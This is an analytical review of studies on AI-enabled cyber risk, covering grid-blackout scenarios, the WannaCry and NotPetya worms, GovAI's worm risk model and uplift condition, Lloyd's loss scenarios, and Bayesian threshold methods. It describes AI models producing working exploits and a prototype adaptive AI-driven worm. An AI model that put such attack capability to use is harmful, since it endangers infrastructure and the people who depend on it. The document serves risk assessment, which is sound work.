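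War removes much of this restraint, so Ukraine is a useful test. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict in 2015, yet the blackout that year lasted only about three hours. Hackers cut power to part of Kyiv a year later. Since the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russia has done far more damage to Ukraine's grid with missiles and drones than with malware. This counts against the idea that a capable state can black out a country at will once it no longer fears retaliation. The evidence is not decisive, because a government already firing missiles has little use for deniability, and missile damage takes longer to repair. A state that wanted to black out the American mainland without firing missiles across an ocean might find hacking more attractive than Russia has. The suspected Iranian attacks on American water systems in 2026 fit a simpler explanation, that a weaker state wanted to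 do more but lacked the means.

Terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than states do, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). But Lloyd's says they have usually preferred attacks that kill many people directly, and Knake doubts that any group has both the intent and the ability to take down the grid. AI would be most worrying if it gave that ability to groups that already have the intent. In that case, GovAI expects the same AI to create even worse dangers elsewhere.

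### If several sectors fail at once

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* (2026) presents a scenario in which AI has already had this effect. In it, Faulhaber imagines the United States in 2030 with mass power cuts, grounded flights, dead phone lines and no access to bank accounts. Hospitals are running on limited backup power, and the government doesn't know who is responsible. He thinks terrorist organisations and even individuals might be able to launch such an attack.

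Faulhaber gives no probability or estimate of losses. His main evidence that the scenario is plausible is that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, but these tasks require none of the coordination that GovAI identifies as the main limit. The United States also has three largely separate grids with more than 7,000 power plants. Attackers would have to black out all three to cut power to the whole country, whereas those in the Lloyd's scenario blacked out only part of one.

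In Lloyd's scenario, banks, phones, fuel pumps and traffic lights all fail because they lose electricity, so attackers would not need to attack each sector separately. A separate attack on communications would delay recovery, though, since crews need to talk to one another to restart a grid. The American response might also be slow. CSIS notes that CISA, the agency that coordinates civilian cyber defence, has no clear authority to direct other parts of government in a crisis, and recommends a physical operations centre where officials could work together if digital communications failed. Knake's priority is for utilities to practise running the grid by hand every year, although he warns that some newer equipment may not allow it.

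In Faulhaber's scenario Americans panic, and Lloyd's expects looting and unrest by the second week. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) uses blackouts after hurricanes to examine the fear of such disorder, and suspects that the fear is greater than the risk. Hurricanes are an imperfect guide, because they come with a warning and people know what caused the damage. Concern about deaths among patients is better founded. Krejsa cites research which found that ransomware attacks on hospitals can raise death rates even when the power and water stay on. Lloyd's expects more deaths from heat, accidents and failed hospital generators, but gives no total, so readers cannot tell from its estimate of trillion-dollar losses how close a long blackout would come to killing people on a civilisation-wide scale.

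## A risk model for self-spreading malware

A *worm* is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next. Once it works, it can reach another million machines with no extra effort from its makers, whereas attackers who want to black out a country have to prepare at many sites. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), another GovAI study, estimates how much AI could add to the damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data.

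### WannaCry and NotPetya

The model builds on two attacks in 2017 that used hacking tools the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed in secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the tools and published them on 14 April. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaws they exploited a month earlier, after a warning from the NSA, but many users had not installed it.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May. North Korean hackers apparently hoped to make money by encrypting people's files and demanding a ransom. The worm infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, including some in England's National Health Service (NHS). Then Marcus Hutchins found that it stopped encrypting files if a certain web address existed, and he registered the address for a small fee. The ransom accounts received only about $250,000.

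NotPetya followed on 27 June, during Russia's conflict with Ukraine. Russian hackers spread it through accounting software that about 80% of Ukrainian companies used. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not have recovered the files. It reached foreign companies such as the shipping firm Maersk through their Ukrainian offices, and also hit companies in Russia.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, but the evidence for both figures is thin. The NotPetya figure relies mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which found $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue among businesses that depended on them. Competitors probably gained some of that revenue, which would make the loss to society smaller. But the study also leaves out governments and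 Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about 75% of the infections. A rougher calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to his country, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. For WannaCry, scaling up the costs to the NHS gives about $1 billion, and assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection gives an upper limit of about $4 billion.

### How much worse they could have been

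WannaCry's makers could have left out the check that stopped it, and NotPetya's makers could have let it spread freely between organisations. Either group could have done more damage by using a flaw that Microsoft had not yet repaired. Halstead and Righetti used four methods to estimate what a worst-case version of such an attack would have cost in 2017.

| Method | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
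|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry keep doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores defenders' response and the shrinking supply of victims |
| Apply NotPetya's claimed cost to Ukraine, 0.5% of GDP, to the whole world | $408 billion | Nobody has verified the claim |
| Replace 5% of the world's 2 billion computers at $500 each | $50 billion | Counts only the computers |
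| Use three worm scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019 | $85 billion to $193 billion | The worm arrives by email, and some calculations are unexplained |

The study prints the third result as $25 billion, but 100 million computers at $500 each cost $50 billion.

The paper's final estimate is roughly $100 billion. This is a judgement, because the methods disagree so much, and it relies heavily on Lloyd's. There are good reasons for rejecting estimates in the trillions. A company that loses a tenth of its computers may have to stop work anyway, so losing the rest adds less damage. Even in the worst of the Lloyd's scenarios, the worm encrypts about 73 million computers, less than 4% of the world's total.

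A worm released today would also face better defences. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software looks for unusual behaviour as well as known malicious code. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat $10 billion and $150 billion as rough lower and upper limits on the damage from a worm today, although they use $1 billion as the lower limit in some calculations. The upper limit is 1.5% of the top rung on the ladder of harm.

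### Why rare exploits are the main limit

An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works without any action by the victim, lets an attacker run code remotely, gives the attacker at least administrator control of the machine, and affects software on more than 10 million systems. They argue that developing an elite exploit is much harder than all the other work of making a destructive worm.

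When releasing worms was easy, plenty of people were willing to do it. Lone hackers released many between 1998 and 2005, some apparently to show off their skill. One of them, ILOVEYOU, took one person about two weeks to write and infected around 50 million computers in 2000. Most of these early worms spread by email and didn't need an advanced exploit. Major worms became rare after Microsoft and other companies improved their email filters and got more users to install updates automatically. Johansmeyer's dataset includes only two major worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, and both appeared within eleven weeks of the NSA leak.

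Prices also suggest that lone hackers can't make elite exploits. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one, whereas the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files costs about $1,000. If lone hackers could make elite exploits, the supply would be large and prices would collapse. Halstead and Righetti also had an AI model search a Google list of 287 previously unknown flaws that attackers had used since 2020. The model identified nine elite exploits, none of them made by a lone hacker, but nobody outside the study has checked its classification.

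Some events after the leak also count against the argument. Anyone could download the tools for free, yet only states are known to have used them for a major worm before most computers were patched. An unidentified developer released a worm that used seven of the NSA's tools but did no damage, and withdrew it within weeks. WannaCry contained serious errors even though state hackers wrote it. The rest of the work therefore also seems too hard for many people, at least when they have only a few months.

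### The model and a worked example

The model divides attackers into five classes, which correspond to the tiers on RAND's scale. For each class *i*:

Chance of attackᵢ = Willingnessᵢ × Capabilityᵢ

Willingness is the chance that at least one member of the class would release a destructive worm in a given year if able to. Capability is the chance that a member of the class could both develop an elite exploit and do the rest of the work. The model then combines the classes:

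Expected damage = [1 − (1 − Chance₁) × (1 − Chance₂) × … × (1 − Chance₅)] × Damage

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. The model covers only the first major worm of the year, because that worm might prompt better defences or inspire imitators, and either would change the risk from the next one.

The table uses the authors' median estimates, assuming no further improvement in AI. The numbers of actors are rough estimates from their survey, and each state counts as one actor.

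| Class | Number of actors | At least one is willing | Can develop the exploit | Can do the rest | Chance of attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists (OC1) | About 1 million | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Lone professionals (OC2) | 10,000–100,000 | 85% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.007% |
| Criminal, terrorist and industrial spying groups (OC3) | 100–1,000 | 4% | 6% | 33% | 0.08% |
| Second-rank cyber states (OC4) | 10–50 | 4% | 33% | 100% | 1.3% |
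| Leading states (OC5) | About 5 | 3% | 95% | 100% | 2.9% |

Together these give a 4.2% chance of a major worm each year. At $10 billion to $150 billion per worm, the expected damage is $420 million to $6.3 billion a year. Almost all of that expected damage comes from states. Most of those willing to release a worm are hobbyists and lone professionals, who can hardly ever make the exploit it needs.

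The number of actors affects the result only through willingness, and Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect a separate term might have been better. Willingness cannot rise above 100%, however many willing people there are. An 85% chance of at least one willing hacker implies an average of about two a year, while a 99% chance implies nearly five. The percentages are similar, but five willing hackers are much more likely than two to include somebody capable.

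### The uplift condition

Halstead and Righetti then ask what would happen if AI made elite exploits easier to develop. They suppose a study finds that access to the most advanced AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers, the OC2 class, to find flaws and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. A developer could test for this directly, which makes it more useful than a vague warning that a model "helps attackers". Unless they state otherwise, they also assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards.

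If the condition holds and nothing else in the table changes, the chance of an attack by a lone professional rises to 85% × 25% × 8%, or 1.7% a year, and the combined chance rises from 4.2% to 5.8%. If AI can also do all the other work, the chance for lone professionals becomes 85% × 25%, or about 21%, and the combined chance is about 25%. AI adds $160 million to $2.4 billion a year to the expected damage in the first case, and $2 billion to $31 billion in the second. In the study's own simulations, the increase is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion.

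So a great deal depends on whether AI can help with the rest of the worm, which the uplift condition doesn't test. Halstead and Righetti think a model that is good at exploits would probably be good at the other tasks, since they may all depend on general programming ability. That seems likely, but a developer that tests only for exploits would be relying on that assumption.

The formula may also understate the effect of uplift, because it treats the members of a class as if they all succeeded or failed together. This assumption is a poor fit for a condition under which a quarter of them succeed. If there are about two willing hackers a year, and each independently has a 2% chance of being capable (25% × 8%), the chance of at least one attack is about 3.7%, more than double the formula's 1.7%.

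### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to get other people's estimates. Some respondents were experts on cybersecurity and on how AI affects it. The others were *superforecasters*, people who had scored highly in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered in July and August 2025. In a second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered.

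Respondents considered a baseline scenario, in which AI improves no further, and an uplift scenario, in which the 25% condition holds. The table gives the median answers from the first wave.

| Estimate for 2026 | Experts: baseline | Experts: uplift | Superforecasters: baseline | Superforecasters: uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
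| Expected damage from all destructive worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled in both groups. The study describes the rise in expected damage as two- to fivefold.

The paper describes its own baseline damage figures as implausible, because they are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year since 2009. Much of the excess comes from very unlikely disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year. That alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected total, and an answer of 0.01% would have added a tenth as much. The proportional increases are somewhat more credible than the dollar figures, since a respondent who exaggerates the damage in both scenarios may still get the ratio right.

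The groups are also less independent than they seem. Respondents had read a 16-page version of the study that left out the authors' probabilities, and some of the experts had commented on drafts. Where the authors thought the evidence on capabilities was ambiguous, they moved their own estimates towards the survey results. The three groups agree that exploits are the main limit, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate studies would be.

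### Disagreement about states and mid-tier groups

Estimates in the second wave differed widely on who would attack and who would be able to. The last row of the table multiplies each group's median estimates, as in the worked example. This is a shortcut, because multiplying medians does not always give the median of the product.

| Baseline estimate for one year | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
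|---|---|---|---|
| At least one OC3 group is willing | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| At least one OC4 state is willing | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| At least one OC5 state is willing | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| An OC3 group can develop the exploit | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| An OC4 state can develop the exploit | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| Implied chance of a major worm | 4% | 38% | 26% |

According to the paper, states probably would not attack with a worm, because worms are hard to aim. Russia has not released another since NotPetya damaged Russian companies, and a government that has an elite exploit can use it for spying instead, which other states tolerate more readily. North Korea has earned far more from targeted theft, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, than from WannaCry. Criminal groups have reasons for caution too. The Ukrainian gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million computers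 but never used them for a significant attack, apparently because the worm had attracted so much attention. Terrorist groups might care less about punishment, but none is known to have launched a major destructive worm.

The paper's low estimate fits the historical record better than the experts' high one. Between 2009 and 2025, only one year, 2017, had a major worm. The experts' 38% annual chance would imply six or seven such years, and the superforecasters' 26% about four. However, respondents may have expected states to become more hostile than they were for most of that period, and the expert medians come from just four people.

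Mid-tier capability is harder to judge from the record. Some experts gave OC4 states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while several others gave them more than 50%. North Korea built WannaCry with a stolen exploit, perhaps because it could not make its own. Or it may have had one and saved it for spying, since it lost nothing by using a leaked one. The difference matters because a state that already has elite exploits gains less from an AI model that can write them.

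### Attackers, defenders and the release of models

AI that finds flaws can help defenders fix them as well as help attackers exploit them. Halstead and Righetti leave the defensive benefit out of their formula because they consider its size too uncertain, but they discuss how it might change over time.

The paper predicts that attackers will gain more in the short term. AI can help both sides find flaws, attackers write exploits and software companies write patches more quickly. It does less to speed up the installation of patches, which depends on millions of users and administrators. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. The paper estimates that for widely used software today, 90% of installations probably happen within two weeks to three months. Attackers can study a patch to work out what flaw it fixes, and they are getting faster at it. Anthropic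 reported that, after Microsoft patched 21 flaws in the core of Windows, its Mythos model produced demonstration exploits for 18 of them, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

Over a longer period, defenders have an advantage that attackers cannot copy, because they can test software before they sell it. Major operating systems get a large update about once a year, so in the risk model this benefit is expected to begin 6 to 12 months after a capable AI model becomes available. The size of the benefit depends partly on whether both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a company repairs 90% of the flaws in a program, and an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random. There is still a 65% chance that at least one of the ten works (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The chance is much lower if both sides use similar AI models and tend to find the same flaws first.

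This uncertainty makes it hard to decide how to release a model that meets the uplift condition. The survey compared unrestricted release with two alternatives. A company could keep control of the model and train it to refuse requests for exploits, or give selected defenders full access for four months before letting everyone download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either alternative would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled users, and that capable groups might steal the model and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that four months would give defenders enough time, and some argued the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit.

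The value of a head start depends on how defenders use the time. If a company finds and fixes a flaw in the fourth month, many of its customers will still not have installed the fix when attackers get the model. If customers installed fixes faster, a head start of any length would be more useful.

### When uplift might arrive

In the study's summary, the median superforecaster expected the uplift condition to hold in 2029 and the median expert in 2031, but the main text gives 2030 and 2032. Halstead and Righetti now say the forecasts "appear conservative" because they predate Anthropic's Mythos model. When Anthropic asked two of its models to write exploits for the same flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits.

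These are the developer's own results. Expert staff produced them with very large computing budgets, so they do not show what a moderately skilled hacker could do in three months. None of the exploits Anthropic described met all four conditions for an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti do not think the uplift condition has been met, but they cannot rule out that a downloadable model without safeguards, as capable as Mythos, would meet it. Attacking a simulated network is a different skill from writing elite exploits. But if the two skills advance together, and downloadable models match the Astra models in 2027, as the NCSC expects, the uplift could come well before the dates respondents gave.

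### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a worm's code stays the same after release. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses an AI model to work out its attacks as it spreads, using computing power taken from the machines it infects. Scientific American reports that the researchers built it in an isolated virtual environment, and that such worms do not depend on a single weakness. An adaptive worm might therefore spread widely without an elite exploit, so a developer watching only for the 25% condition could miss the danger. But the worm's need for computing power might slow it down, because many ordinary computers cannot run a capable AI model.

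The damage term counts only economic losses. Both worms of 2017 hit hospitals, and NotPetya infected every Windows computer in one American hospital network. A worm that disabled hospitals in many countries at once could kill patients, but the model would count only the lost income and the cost of repairs. The model also leaves out political consequences, such as a third country joining a war after a worm aimed at another target damages its economy.

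Halstead and Righetti include wartime in their estimate of states' willingness, but they do not model a worm as a deliberate weapon in a war between great powers. They cite forecasts that put the chance of war between leading states at 0.4% to 4% a year, and assume a 20% to 50% chance that one of them would release a destructive worm if war came. Together, these give a 0.1% to 2% chance each year of both war and such a release. That annual figure suits an AI developer deciding on safeguards for the coming year, but a government planning for such a war should start from the 20% to 50% chance that applies once war has begun.

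## Loss estimates from insurers and probabilistic models

The damage figure in the worm model comes largely from scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019. Lloyd's has since produced much larger scenarios, about the failure of systems on which the whole world economy depends. Its modellers estimate the cost of a given disaster, while other researchers estimate an attacker's chance of getting through each step of an attack.

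### Two Lloyd's scenarios

Insurers use a *stress scenario*, a description of one severe event, to check whether they could pay the resulting claims. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack on a major payment system. They estimated an average loss to the world economy of $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States and $470 billion in China.

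To estimate the GDP lost to an attack, modellers forecast GDP for each year without the attack (the baseline) and with it, then add up the differences. Suppose the baseline for world output is $100 trillion this year and grows by 3% a year. If the attack leaves output 2.5% below the baseline in the first year and 1% below it in the second, and the economy has recovered by the third, the loss is $2.5 trillion plus $1.03 trillion, or about $3.5 trillion. In this example, world output would still grow by about 0.4% in the year of the attack, whereas it shrank in 2020.

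Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* projects a full recovery by the third year. It bases each country's loss partly on its online shopping and financial sector, then adds these losses together.

Lloyd's modelled three severities and gave each a probability. The loss for the middle one is inferred here from the other published figures.

| Severity | Probability | Five-year loss | Contribution to expected loss |
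|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | $73 billion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9 trillion | About $46 billion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | $19 billion |

The probabilities of the three attacks add up to 3.94%. The $3.5 trillion is the average loss if one of them happens, and multiplying it by 3.94% gives Lloyd's expected loss of about $140 billion.

Lloyd's describes the percentages as chances over the next five years, but also calls the three severities 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events. A 1-in-30-year event has a chance of about 3.3% each year. If the percentages are annual, the chance of an attack within five years is about 18%, and the expected five-year loss is nearly five times as large as it would be if the percentages covered the whole period.

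The probabilities are also hard to reconcile with Lloyd's description of the industry. Most payment companies run their own software, and strict rules keep card payments, stored data and interbank lending separate. Lloyd's says an attack would therefore have to be extremely sophisticated to spread through the system, and admits that there are few precedents for estimating its cost or frequency. Yet it expects an attack roughly once in 30 years that costs at least $2.2 trillion, about 220 times the usual estimate for NotPetya.

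The second scenario is a war that disrupts world trade. Lloyd's (2024) puts the average loss at $14.5 trillion over five years, and the range at $7.8 trillion to $50 trillion. Most of the loss comes from destroyed infrastructure in the war zone, sanctions and blocked shipping routes. Europe could lose up to $3.4 trillion, partly because its factories depend on imported semiconductors. Even the mildest version costs more than the $5.5 trillion that Stix and colleagues assumed for a conflict over Taiwan, although their figure excludes the direct costs of fighting. The loss in the worst version is five times the top rung of the ladder of harm. Lloyd's says it assigned probabilities to the three severities, but its announcement omits them, so readers cannot calculate an expected loss. The estimates also measure only lost GDP and so exclude deaths, which would matter most in a war between great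 powers.

Lloyd's built neither scenario around AI, so an analyst who wants to add AI has to decide which numbers it would change. In the payment scenario, doubling all three probabilities would add about $140 billion to the expected loss, and so would moving one percentage point of probability from the mildest attack to the most extreme one. But doubling the probabilities would raise the chance of a $16 trillion attack from 0.12% to 0.24%, while moving the percentage point would raise it to 1.12%. Because the expected loss is almost the same in both cases, a government worried about civilisation-scale harm would need to see the probability of the most extreme attack as well.

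### Splitting an attack into stages

Murray and colleagues estimate losses by starting with the attacker. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They chose nine combinations of actor, target and method that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI.

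This selection dropped attacks by hobbyists on critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally can't carry them out. That is reasonable for a model of the present, but it excludes one of the changes that people fear most from AI, which is that hobbyists could gain this ability. The change would also be difficult to add later, because if no hobbyist attacks a power company today, the starting figure is zero and any percentage increase leaves it at zero.

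The next step is to divide each attack into stages. Murray and colleagues took these from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods from the American non-profit MITRE. Its 14 types of stage include getting into a network, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines and causing the intended effect. An attack succeeds only if every stage in the model does, so its overall chance of success is the chance of passing the first stage, multiplied by the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on.

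The figures without AI come from incident data, case studies and an expert's review of each model. To estimate the figures with AI, the team had to relate test results to real attacks. It used tasks from Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Estimators imagined an AI that could solve a particular task and all easier ones, then judged how each quantity in the model would change if attackers had that AI.

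The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a group discussion. For the other eight models, an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

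A *Bayesian network* connects all these quantities in a diagram. Each node holds the probabilities for one uncertain quantity, and arrows show which quantities influence which others. Here the AI's test results influence the stages, the number of attackers and the damage. A *Monte Carlo simulation* then calculates the total by drawing a random value for every quantity from an estimator's ranges and multiplying the values. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses. Each draw uses only one estimator's figures, so if an estimator is pessimistic about every stage, that pessimism carries through to the total.

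### Sabotage at a regional utility

One model covers an attack by an OC4 group on an American electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers. Murray and colleagues describe utilities of this kind as "compliant on paper but vulnerable in reality". As in their model of a much larger utility, the group is preparing for a future crisis and wants to avoid full-scale retaliation. It gets in through a flaw in a remote-access product, unknown to the product's maker, then moves from the office network to the operational technology and opens breakers in many places. Tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days, which also affects hospitals, phone networks and factories.

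The damage would be small compared with that in the grid studies. Two days without power for 80,000 customers would cost about $57 million, at GovAI's cost of $143 per person per day and 2.5 people per customer. That is less than a hundredth of the lowest level on the scale of harm.

The simulation suggests that the AI systems of 2025 already raised the risk to the utility, as they did in seven of the nine models. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise it further. AI systems have since carried out complete attacks on simulated networks, so today's systems are probably closer to that hypothetical AI than to those of 2025. The simulation also suggests that the most capable AI would lead more groups to attack large utilities, although successful attacks would increase less at large utilities than at small ones.

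In the other two models, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts said that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other cause is statistical. Suppose the best guess for the damage is $10 million, but it could be as low as $1 million or as high as $100 million. The simulation uses a standard formula for the average of such a range:

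(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

This gives $23.5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but narrows the range to between $5 million and $15 million, the average falls to $10 million. The estimated damage more than halves, although nobody has given a reason why AI would reduce the victims' losses. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often narrowed ranges in this way, and the utility model uses the same simulated experts.

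In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by a factor of more than ten. If the same bias affects the utility model, its results are too low.

### How modest gains multiply

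The following example uses the same structure for a utility, with invented numbers. AI raises each of the seven inputs by a fifth.

| Input or result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack such utilities | 4 | 4.8 |
| Attempts per group in a year | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of getting into the office network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then gaining control of key accounts | 50% | 60% |
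| Chance of then reaching the operational technology | 25% | 30% |
| Chance of then causing a blackout | 40% | 48% |
| **Chance that the whole attempt succeeds** | **2.5%** | **5.2%** |
| Damage from a success | $50 million | $60 million |
| **Expected damage in a year** | **$2.5 million** | **$9.0 million** |

Together, four 20% increases roughly double the chance of success (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1), and seven multiply the expected damage by about 3.6. A test of only one stage would show a 20% improvement and miss most of the effect.

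The calculation assumes that passing one stage does not change an attacker's chance of passing the next. But some utilities are better defended than others at every stage. Suppose that half are weak, so that an attacker's chance at each stage is 1.5 times the figure in the table, and the rest are strong, so that it is 0.5 times that figure. The average chance at each stage, taken alone, stays the same. But an attacker who has got into an office network is probably facing a weak utility, so the chance of passing the second stage rises from 50% to 62.5%. The overall chance without AI becomes 6.4%, more than double the original figure. AI still doubles it, to 13.3%.

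AI's help may also be correlated across stages. It might raise the chance of success by 40% at every stage, or not help at all because real networks differ too much from test ones. If the two are equally likely, the average gain at each stage is still 20%, but the overall chance of success is either 2.5% or 9.6%. The average of these is 6.1%, only slightly above the earlier 5.2%, but it doesn't show that the risk has either stayed the same or almost quadrupled.

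Murray and colleagues account for differences between utilities by asking for the chance of passing each stage after success at the previous one. The shared test results and the single-estimator draws capture some of the correlation in AI's help. Murray and colleagues still treat every stage as pass or fail, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces that later help the defenders counts as fully successful at that stage.

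### From networks to thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the thresholds AI developers had published for how much cyber risk is too much. Many use undefined words such as "meaningful", treat danger as all-or-nothing, or don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A few are more precise. The company Magic, for example, would act if its model cut an expert attacker's cost of breaking critical infrastructure, or of finding previously unknown flaws, to a tenth or less.

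Jackson and colleagues also criticise developers for comparing each new model with earlier AI systems rather than with a world without AI. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 20%, the total risk would grow about sixfold, although no model would look alarming compared with the one before.

One proposal is to replace the vague wording of risk thresholds with a Bayesian network. Analysts break a threshold into elements, such as the attacker's skill and the quality of the code an AI can write, and make each one a node. They assign probabilities to the nodes using tests, incident data and expert opinion. The last node gives the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. When new evidence arrives for one node, the network recalculates the rest.

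Analysts can combine an expert's opinion with data by treating the opinion as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert thinks 20% of an AI model's attack code is of expert quality, and the analysts give this opinion the weight of ten observations. Testers then examine ten samples and find that six are of expert quality. The combined estimate is (2 + 6) ÷ 20, or 40%. If the chance of more than $1 billion of damage in a year is 10% with expert-quality code and 1% without it, the overall chance rises from 2.8% to 4.6%, and a developer whose limit was 4% would have to act.

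If the analysts had instead given the same opinion the weight of 90 observations, the combined estimate would be 24% and the chance of serious damage about 3.2%, which is below the limit. The decision therefore depends on how much the analysts trust one expert. Critics can see this choice in a network and dispute it, which is much harder when a company only announces that the uplift is not "meaningful".

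Jackson and colleagues offer a method but don't say what the limit should be. They regard the point at which risk becomes intolerable as a social question rather than a statistical one, and note that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks have little influence over the companies that create the risk. They also warn that security companies, whose reports are a major source of data, may exaggerate threats to sell products. They propose, as one check, testing whether a network can predict new incidents, such as the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. This would be a good test for common crimes like phishing, but catastrophic attacks are too rare for it to work.

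### Asking underwriters to price a story

A network can cover only the events that its designers thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that institutions keep imagining new events and pass them to insurance underwriters to price. The proposal is modelled on a US government programme that backs terrorism insurance. The programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the time of day and the wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, so insurers had no past losses to base their estimates on.

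Under the proposal, one group would write equally detailed stories about disasters involving AI. Underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. An agency would add these estimates to those for disasters that have already occurred, publish the total and commission the next story.

A formal model describes how much expected loss an analyst leaves out by failing to think of possible disasters. For example, a disaster that costs $1 trillion and happens on average once in 200 years adds $5 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it will, on average, leave out 70% of that amount, or $3.5 billion a year.

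However, the model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Nobody can check this for events that have never happened, and underwriters who read the same frightening story may all make the same mistake. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that anxious estimates could lead a regulator to block a technology without good reason, and they recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters. This should help, but the underwriters still have to read the story, and Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the invasion of Poland suggests that rich detail will make it seem more likely.

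Adding up scenarios can count the same loss twice. A blackout that leads to a war, for example, could appear once as an infrastructure disaster and again as a military one. The total can also leave losses out. A bomb on one particular corner in Atlanta has almost no chance of happening, so its price is of little use unless the underwriters know which other cities and weapons it represents.

### Fat tails

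Losses have a *fat tail* when rare, enormous events account for a large share of the total. If a cyber disaster costing more than $10 billion had a 10% chance each year, and the chance fell tenfold whenever the loss grew tenfold, a loss above $100 billion would have a 1% chance and one above $1 trillion a 0.1% chance. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion would then add about $2.3 billion a year to the expected loss, as would losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion and losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

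Twenty years of records would have an 82% chance of containing no loss above $100 billion. In that case, an analyst who averaged the records would miss two-thirds of the expected loss from disasters between $10 billion and $10 trillion. Extending the range to $100 trillion would add another $2.3 billion a year, and with no upper limit the expected loss would be infinite. The formal model in *Dark Speculation* works only if the average loss is finite. In practice it must be, because the total that could be lost is limited, but the estimate depends on where the analyst sets that limit.

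Murray and colleagues' simulation uses ranges with fixed upper limits, which prevent absurd results but also exclude any disaster larger than the ranges allow. Their human experts' estimates were still very lopsided. In the ransomware model, the average loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues say that extreme losses probably need separate treatment, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a certain amount.

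### Are rough numbers better than none?

Sparse data weakens every part of these models. Attackers rarely publish their failures, so nobody knows how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds, and many successes go unreported too. A result such as "3.6 times the risk" can therefore look far more exact than the evidence justifies.

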